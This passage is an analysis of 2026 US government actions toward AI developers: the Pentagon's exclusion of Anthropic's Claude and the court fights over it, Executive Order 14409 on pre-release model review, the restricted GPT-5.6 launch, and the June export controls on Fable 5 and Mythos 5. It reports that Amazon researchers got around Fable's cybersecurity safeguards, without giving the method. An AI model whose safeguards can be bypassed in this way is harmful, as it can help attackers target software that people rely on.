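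The exclusion's reach is less clear in practice. Steptoe notes that the Pentagon has not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The Pentagon has also suggested that contractors can't use Claude on certain systems even for work outside a Pentagon contract. A contractor that runs its Pentagon and other work on one network might have to remove Claude from that network or build a separate one. Steptoe thinks such a demand may go beyond the statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* nevertheless advises contractors to treat the designation as binding.

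The split also makes legal advice go out of date quickly. After Lin's August ruling, an article on Mondaq told contractors that they were no longer legally required to certify that they weren't using Claude. But the Section 4713 designation still applied, and a month later the D.C. Circuit upheld it.

### Where the cases stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, and that the judges had ignored direct evidence of retaliation. A week later, former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and Catholic theologians filed briefs in support (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

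On 18 November, the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government told the court the case raises no legal question of broad significance. This argument is hard to accept because Katsas's definition of "manipulate" would apply to any company that sells technology to a federal agency.

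Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case. The court had not announced a decision at that point. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. These cases show that the judges are willing to reverse such rulings, but not how often they leave them in place. A rehearing would not automatically lift the exclusion while the judges considered the case.

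National Law Review reported after the September decision that nothing further had happened in the California case since Lin's permanent injunction. The government's appeal from her preliminary injunction had been on hold only until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### How much protection the courts gave

Anthropic waited 17 days for its first injunction, 171 days for final judgment in California and 200 days for a ruling in the D.C. Circuit. The first injunction came early enough to make a difference. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue.

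The D.C. Circuit ruled too late to save much of Anthropic's military business. The Pentagon had given its offices 180 days from early March to remove Claude, a period that ended about three weeks before the ruling. By then Michael had reported that most classified work had moved to other models. Even if Anthropic had won, the court would not have ordered the Pentagon to move that work back to Claude.

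The exclusion from Pentagon work does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much overall. It stayed in force throughout the spring, yet the company's run-rate revenue more than tripled between February and May. The D.C. Circuit's judges were therefore probably right in April that the financial harm was contained. Lin pointed out that such growth is weak evidence about the effects of the broader measures, because her injunction had suspended them.

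Officials also gained from having two statutes to choose from, because Hegseth could lose under one and keep the exclusion under the other. Anthropic had to win both cases to clear its name. It could pay lawyers for both and survive seven months without Pentagon contracts, but a small defence contractor with no other customers could have gone bankrupt before either court reached a final judgment.

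## Whether government review before release is voluntary

A company can challenge a designation in court because an official has signed it. In 2026 officials also began asking developers to show them new models before release, and a developer that agrees has little to challenge. A single model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, changed minds in Washington. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

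Anthropic kept the model from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which gave it to organisations that maintain important software so they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had similar tools. The company chose the partners itself, and Anthropic (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first members.

Trump had not made cybersecurity a priority until then. Axios pointed out in May that he had cut the budget and staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. Mythos and a similar OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, alarmed officials enough to make cybersecurity a priority. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials publicly described their plans as an "FDA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration must approve a medicine before anyone can sell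 it, so the comparison implied licensing.

### From testing agreements to a cancelled signing

The first step was much milder. On 5 May CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older partnerships. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often hand over versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can see what a model can do. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement mentions "voluntary product improvements" but no power to stop a release.

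Within a week the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found an error message there on 11 May, and later a link to CAISI's own site. The deletion was an early sign that the administration was uneasy about being seen to review models. It doesn't show that anyone cancelled the agreements, and CAISI tested an OpenAI model that summer.

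The White House was meanwhile drafting an executive order. Axios described a draft under which developers would share a model with the government at least 90 days before public release. In *White House postpones executive order on AI*, CNN's Gold and Holmes reported that a version called for a review of up to 90 days and that some of the companies wanted closer to 14.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. A senior official told Politico, according to The Daily Beast, that the review wasn't mandatory but that "we did get an agreement from all of them". OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor. Trump cancelled the ceremony after David Sacks called him. White House officials had thought Sacks supported the order, but the night before, he began to worry that a voluntary review might one day become compulsory.

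Who else lobbied against the order is less clear. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk called a similar account false and wrote that Trump had talked to him only after declining to sign, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Some in the industry had narrower concerns about why the Treasury should lead work on software flaws and whether a developer could still give its model to allied governments for their own tests during the 90 days.

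### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, this time without a ceremony. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with four parts:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for measuring how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
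2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on falls into this group.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government has to protect the developer's secrets.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals.

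In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Sean Cooksey called the cut from 90 days to 30 a minor win for the industry. Cooksey, who works at BGR and is a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the order was otherwise substantially the same as the earlier drafts. The win may be smaller than it looks, because the draft's 90 days ended at public release, while the order's 30 days end at release to trusted partners. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have exclusive access. A developer could spend 30 days with the government and another 60 with the partners, and its customers would wait as long as they would have under the draft.

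Trump also forbade officials to read the section on frontier models as authorising any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Anthropic's newest models under export law ten days later without contradicting the order.

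The choice of trusted partners may matter more than the review itself. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the earlier draft, conceded that it gave officials a way to pick winners and losers. A bank with early access to a model can fix its software before criminals get the same capability, while other banks have to wait. Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders would struggle to tell whether officials had chosen fairly.

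### What the agencies delivered

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would keep organisations from duplicating each other's scans, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which to fix first. The White House (2026) announced it in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle, about two weeks after the deadline. It was already receiving vulnerability reports, so officials may have formed it on time and announced it later.

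The review framework was due by 1 August. On 3 August an official confirmed that it was complete but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The benchmark and the thresholds are classified. The framework is not, but the White House kept it private, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

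Most public information about the framework comes from people who attended briefings on 4 August. They told Axios that it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer doesn't release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would be in a secure environment that logs access, and only some employees could use it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

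Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. This is odd from a security standpoint, since a developer can withdraw a closed model if something goes wrong but can't recall an open one. The exemption makes sense if the scheme depends on cooperation. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who thought the scheme was never suited to the Chinese open models Kimi K3 and Qwen, whose makers have no reason to cooperate with Washington.

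Accounts differ on how much the companies helped to write the framework. Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and Axios reported that companies had sent back changes. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said that these three firms and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing. Both could be true if the companies had seen a draft but not the final version. At the briefing they could read the document but not scan or photograph it, so they have since had to rely on memory. In September one person involved summed up the government's definition of a covered model to Axios as "you know what I mean", and people involved said they still didn't know how to start a review or who would carry it out.

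### GPT-5.6 and the choice of partners

Officials began to influence releases before the framework was in place. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked OpenAI to release its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI had been discussing the models with officials for about a month and expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it hadn't expected such strict limits.

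The officials had some reason for concern. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the company's largest model, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its own safety rules.

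OpenAI started a limited preview on 26 June with around 20 companies. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reported that the administration would approve customers case by case, using unclear criteria. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, writing that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. But it objected that such a process keeps the best tools from network defenders and others, and wrote that it shouldn't "become the long-term default". Altman told staff that the arrangement was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information.

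CAISI tested the models while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July. OpenAI scheduled the launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview's partners got access.

Sacks, who had left his White House post, thought the restrictions on OpenAI and Anthropic broke with the policy of out-innovating China that Trump had announced a year earlier. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote, as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

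On 17 July CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that officials were now deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, required government approval. According to Quartz (2026), Gold Eagle would become the central body for these decisions. Trump's order had given the clearinghouse only the job of finding and repairing software flaws.

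The White House denied that it approves releases and said that participation was voluntary. The denial can be reconciled with CNBC's report, because officials could approve a list of early partners without approving the later public launch. It is harder to reconcile with the GPT-5.6 launch, which went ahead only after the administration lifted its restrictions.

### A test of voluntariness

A review is usually called voluntary if no law requires it, but the Supreme Court has long recognised that an official can coerce someone without giving a legal order. It is more useful to ask whether the firm can decline, what would happen if it did, and whether it knows the criteria, because a firm that doesn't know them can't judge whether refusing is safe.

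| Step | Can a firm decline? | Cost of declining | Does it know the criteria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, May | Yes | No known penalty | Partly; it knows the main subjects of the tests, and there is no published pass mark |
| Order 14409 as written, June | Yes | None in the order itself | Not fully; the benchmark is classified, though agencies may share their assessments |
| Request to OpenAI, June | Yes in law, doubtful in practice | Possibly export controls | No published criteria |
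| Approval of partners, July | Disputed | Unknown | No published criteria |
| Framework, August | Yes on paper | Loss of official goodwill, perhaps more | Only vaguely if it attended the briefing, and hardly at all if it didn't |

The CAISI agreements are fairly clearly voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted similar testing in 2024, under a different president and before anyone had restricted a model. Companies also benefit from the tests, because government evaluators know about threats that company staff may not.

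The request that OpenAI limit its launch was largely not voluntary. No statute required the company to comply, but two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had used export controls on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had taken the models offline for everyone. If OpenAI had gone ahead, it would have risked similar controls on its most important product. A 13-day delay was minor by comparison. Even a company certain of its legal rights would probably have complied, so OpenAI's compliance is very weak evidence of whether it was willing, and its public complaints are better evidence.

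This argument has a gap, because nobody has published a message in which an official threatened OpenAI with export controls. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model, which gives it a reason to describe the situation politely. It may also have thought the government's concerns about the risks were reasonable.

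The August framework is difficult to judge because so few people have read it. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Losing that goodwill could be expensive for a firm that has large federal contracts or needs export licences. Firms outside the briefings have not been able to read the framework, and people in the industry told Semafor that such firms might not opt in because they know too little about it. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller labs also fear losing customers if buyers come to prefer models that look "government-approved".

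### Licensing in practice, or cooperation led by industry

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that Trump now sets the standards for new models and decides who gets them early and when the public may have them. He thinks these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime", and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. The two agree on this even though Conner's think tank is on the left and wants Congress to regulate frontier models, while Thierer generally opposes such regulation.

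Conner also worries that officials could abuse the process, for example by secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. He offers no evidence that they have done anything like this, but under a secret process neither the Democrats nor the public would be likely to find out.

Calling the scheme "licensing" overstates how much it covers. A licensing system normally applies to every firm in a market, and this one leaves out open models and probably many less advanced developers. The term also implies protections that OpenAI did not have in June. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can read the requirements, demand a decision and appeal against a refusal, and OpenAI could do none of these things.

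The milder reading is that officials and companies are working out a sensible response to a new danger. Victoria Espinel, who leads the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed a "voluntary and phased approach" in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. The industry had influence. Its allies stopped the first version of the order, the review period shrank by two-thirds on paper, and some companies apparently edited the framework. Anthropic had also chosen to limit Mythos Preview in April, which suggests that developers would stage some releases without pressure.

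This reading fits how the policy was drafted better than how it has been used. Helping to write general rules gives a company little protection when officials ask it to hold back a finished model and its competitors are about to release theirs. Espinel was also commenting on the order's text, before officials had asked OpenAI for anything. The law firm featured in Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* read the same text more cautiously. It thought participation might be close to mandatory, because a company that declined would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

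The order is voluntary, but the government came close to licensing individual models in June and early July, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. It is much less certain that this continued once the framework was in place. Companies would mostly comply whether review was voluntary or mandatory in practice, so more examples of compliance won't show which it is.

A refusal would be far more informative. If a developer of a covered model turned down a request, released the model on its own schedule and faced no consequences, the milder reading would be much better supported. If the Commerce Department instead restricted that model after the refusal, having not restricted an equally capable one, Conner would be right. No such refusal is publicly known.

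In the meantime, records could help show whether review is voluntary. The messages between the two White House offices and OpenAI would show whether anyone mentioned export controls or contracts. The partner lists would show whether officials ever rejected a name a company had proposed, and why. If they approved every name within a day, their approval was close to a formality. Investigators could also compare waiting times, since a company on bad terms with the White House should not wait longer than a favoured one whose model got similar test results.

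Several senators have already written to the administration asking for information about the framework. Committees in the next Congress could back such questions with subpoenas. They could start by asking about Astra, which OpenAI released by early September. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. Officials had held back Sol even though it was below that level, so they ought to be able to explain how they handled a more dangerous model.

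## Whether emergency orders to one firm protect the public: the June 2026 export controls

On 12 June, two weeks before OpenAI's restricted launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to its two newest models, and within five hours nobody could use them. An order like this can do more good than harm if it stops dangers that slower rules would miss. Whether this one did depends largely on how dangerous the models were and what the government gained by acting so fast.

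### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told the government several times that Fable was coming and that officials had not objected. Anthropic itself says officials explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

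The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the added organisations, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

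Amazon's researchers found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

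On Friday morning senior officials met to discuss the model. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that they ran Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof". A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Amodei joined three calls with officials and argued that the bypass was too narrow to matter much. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

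Amodei realised that the letter meant taking the models offline and phoned Lutnick that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, a US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the company could have avoided the controls. David Sacks wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Other officials called the controls a last resort after hours of requests, according to *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's* Mythos model (Nolan, 2026). But if Anthropic really had 90 minutes, it could hardly have built and tested a new safeguard in that time, so the only practical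 choice was to withdraw the models.

### How Anthropic got the models back

By Sunday 14 June, Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington. That day more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and the total later passed 120. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, so it had good reason to settle quickly.

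Discussions resumed, with Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown taking a larger part. Amodei took a "hands-off role", which reduced friction, according to Fortune (2026). CAISI and the NSA rejected the company's first changes as inadequate, the US official told Axios. Agency heads gradually approved later ones.

Lutnick eased the controls in two steps. The table uses the text of his letters as reported in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

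| Letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | What Lutnick reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign destination or foreign person | Same as Fable 5 | Controls last "until further notice" |
| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for listed organisations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's foreign employees | He may change the list at any time |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed | Commerce may reimpose controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments |

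According to the last letter, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it will give officials expanded early access to a model and its safeguards when the model materially advances capabilities that matter to national security. It will also share its threat reports with officials before publishing them, set up teams to work on government priorities, and provide computing power for government tests and research. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases, but the filter also blocks more harmless coding requests from ordinary programmers.

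Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the controls, objects that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm had an interest in the case, but its objection is fair because the condition for reimposing the controls, "should circumstances change," could cover almost anything.

### Turning remote use into an export

The Commerce Department usually controls exports through published rules that apply to every seller of an item. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can act much faster with an is-informed letter, which it sends privately to one company to require a licence for a named item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment, and doesn't apply to competitors selling something similar. According to Just Security, the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips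 and chipmaking equipment to China.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

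An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026). The second power fits the danger Lutnick described, but his order was broader, covering a hospital in Britain as well as a spy agency in Beijing.

He was also the first to treat an AI model itself as a controlled item. A Biden rule from January 2025 would have controlled model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it.

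Treating remote use as an export was a bigger change. When a customer abroad uses Fable, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the customer receives only an answer. The bureau had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown. In January the House had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department power over remote access, so its members evidently doubted that the department already had it.

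The order applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If a company in California releases controlled technology to a Canadian engineer who works there on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule would not apply if she were a permanent US resident.

The rule fits fairly well when a foreign national works at Anthropic and handles Fable's weights, because the weights are the technology. If she instead works for a software company and asks Fable to check her code, she gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model. Lutnick's order covered her in both jobs, while an American colleague needed no licence. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that nothing in the order would have stopped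 that colleague from forwarding her Fable's answers.

The government has two possible replies. One is that access gives away some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters this by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program, but the regulations still don't count sharing the program with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

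The other reply is that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it helps someone build a cyberweapon, as Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. This would support controls on dangerous answers. It would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't be trusted to block such answers, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

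Lutnick's reported remark to Amodei adds to the doubt. Export law lets the department control what foreigners receive. If he meant to take the models away from Americans too, he was using that law to order a domestic recall, and no statute plainly gives him that power over AI models.

### No interagency review and no court ruling

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but Kessler said they don't have to approve is-informed letters (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that the order was based on a phone call. He said the government had evaluated the risks itself, though CAISI does that work, not his bureau.

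Kessler's explanation does not settle whether the department met the conditions for using Section 4817. Two Democrats and two Republicans had already raised this question in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public-notice process that, in their reading, the section requires before officials identify a model as an emerging technology. If it hadn't, they asked what allowed it to skip the process.

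A court might have answered this question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to strike down the order. Legion claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which a related sanctions law protects.

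Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge decided whether using a model remotely counts as an export, so the department can use the same theory against another company. An order that lasts less than three weeks will often end before a court can rule on it.

### Whether the flaw was dangerous

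Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that, according to one source, officials also suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Such access would be a strong reason to act quickly, but officials have published no evidence of it, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the suspicion with the company. Officials told Axios they left other developers alone because no other model on the market was above the level Mythos had set.

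Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only a few minor software flaws, all previously known. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) added that probably no developer can make a model impossible to trick, and argued that no frontier firm could release anything if every narrow bypass led to a recall.

It later gave the same tasks to eight other models. All eight could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report, including Anthropic's older Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, so a Chinese intelligence officer didn't need Fable for that task. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report after Anthropic shared it with her, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

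These tests support Anthropic's account of what the bypass produced, but they can't show what else it might have produced. A task easy enough for eight other models doesn't reveal how much help a skilled attacker could get from Fable on a hard one. Anthropic answers that it deliberately set its filters to block many harmless requests, and that the bypass got through only this outer margin. An independent tester could check this by trying the bypass on tasks that only a model as capable as Mythos can do.

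CAISI's view is unclear. Anthropic reported that the agency's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI was also one of the two agencies that rejected the first repairs. Very good safeguards can still have a gap worth closing, though such a gap is a better reason to demand a repair than to shut down a model worldwide.

### What the order achieved

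Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best argument for the order. Officials should stop access first and settle the technical merits later, it argues, because a company can switch a model back on but nobody can undo an attack on a hospital. This argument is convincing for a pause of a few days while experts examine a reported flaw, but less so for a shutdown of more than two weeks, especially once Anthropic had shown that other available models could do the same things.

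The shutdown also created security risks. Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards, but Lutnick's order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and repair flaws in important software. Even the approved organisations lost it for two weeks, so any flaws they would have found in that time stayed open longer. The order probably sped up the repair of Fable, since a source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated. Still, the public was quite possibly no safer overall.

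The case for the order is stronger if it won lasting commitments. Some of the commitments were not new, because Anthropic had let the government test its models before release since 2024 and had spent ten weeks working with officials on the policy behind Order 14409. The company describes its promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals. General rules could have required early testing and incident reports from every developer, but Congress had passed none by June. Congress would also be unlikely to make a company donate computing power. The government therefore got some commitments sooner than it would have through a statute, including a few that a statute might never have required.

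But those promises bind only Anthropic and do nothing about a similar flaw in a Google model. The government also hasn't published their specific terms, so outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic is keeping them. Lutnick can reimpose the controls, which is a stronger means of enforcement than the Accord's signatories accepted in September, but he alone decides when Anthropic has fallen short.

There is better evidence that the order increased the government's leverage. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in Order 14409. Trump had called that path voluntary. In September, Lutnick said the administration trusted Anthropic again because "they've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

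The evidence does not prove that officials meant to punish Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Hegseth celebrated the order, but Sacks denied any connection to the dispute. Officials also held back OpenAI's Sol, which suggests that the developer's identity was not their only concern. But OpenAI received only a request, after weeks of talks, while Anthropic received an order after one afternoon of calls.

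Amazon's full report and the government's test results would be the best evidence of whether the danger justified the order. The four House members asked for those results and asked whether the department had judged every developer's models by the same standard. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, so in June it could have searched its records to see whether anyone besides Amazon had used the bypass, and for what. Evidence of an attack in those first few days would make the case for the shutdown much stronger. Notes from Friday's calls could show whether Amodei refused to repair the flaw, as Sacks claims, or only refused to withdraw both models within 90 minutes.

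## How firms respond, and who has more leverage

In March, Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's measures. In June, it obeyed the Commerce Department's export order within five hours and sent technical staff to Washington to negotiate. The same executives made both decisions, but they had far more to lose in June, when the order took the company's two newest models off the market. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, about a day and a half of sales at the rate Anthropic reported in May.

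### Seven kinds of response

| Response | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suing | Anthropic, March 2026 | An injunction after 17 days and a win in California, but the Pentagon may still keep Claude out of its own work |
| Taking business that a rival refused | OpenAI signs a classified agreement, 27 February | A Pentagon customer, a backlash among ChatGPT users and an amendment within three days |
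| Complying in excess of the order | Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for Americans as well as foreigners, 12 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls after 18 days, in return for commitments |
| Offering early access | OpenAI discusses GPT-5.6 with officials for about a month | Officials limit the preview to about 20 partners, then clear a broad launch within two weeks |
| Lobbying in private | Industry allies object to the draft order on model reviews, May | Trump cancels the signing, and the review period falls from 90 days to 30 |
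| Asking for regulation | Anthropic endorses California's SB 53 | The law takes effect in January 2026 |
| Funding campaigns | Two rival AI funds spend on the 2026 midterms | Both elect allies, and both lose expensive races |

Firms often combine these responses. Amodei had dinner with Trump in the autumn while Anthropic was still fighting Trump's officials in court, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

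Anthropic's lawsuit quickly restored much of its legal position. On 6 April the government told Judge Lin that it had withdrawn its guidance against Claude, restored agencies' access and instructed contractors to reinstate Claude (Mondaq). Lin's injunction did much less to win back the Pentagon, which remained free to buy elsewhere. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune (2026)).

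The lawsuit also brought Anthropic support from companies and people who could have stayed quiet. The day after Anthropic sued, Microsoft (2026) filed a brief backing its request for an emergency order, even though Microsoft competes with Anthropic for business customers and sells to the Pentagon. Microsoft was not neutral, since Anthropic has agreed to spend $31 billion on its cloud services, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's share prospectus. Still, the Pentagon signed a classified-network agreement with Microsoft seven weeks after the brief, so a large supplier could evidently take Anthropic's side in court without losing the Pentagon's business. It is much less certain that a small supplier could do the same.

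Employees of OpenAI and Google also backed Anthropic, although both companies stood to gain from its exclusion. They risked less than a company would, because an official can't cancel a researcher's contract. They also had little influence over their employers' sales, and Google accepted the Pentagon's terms in April.

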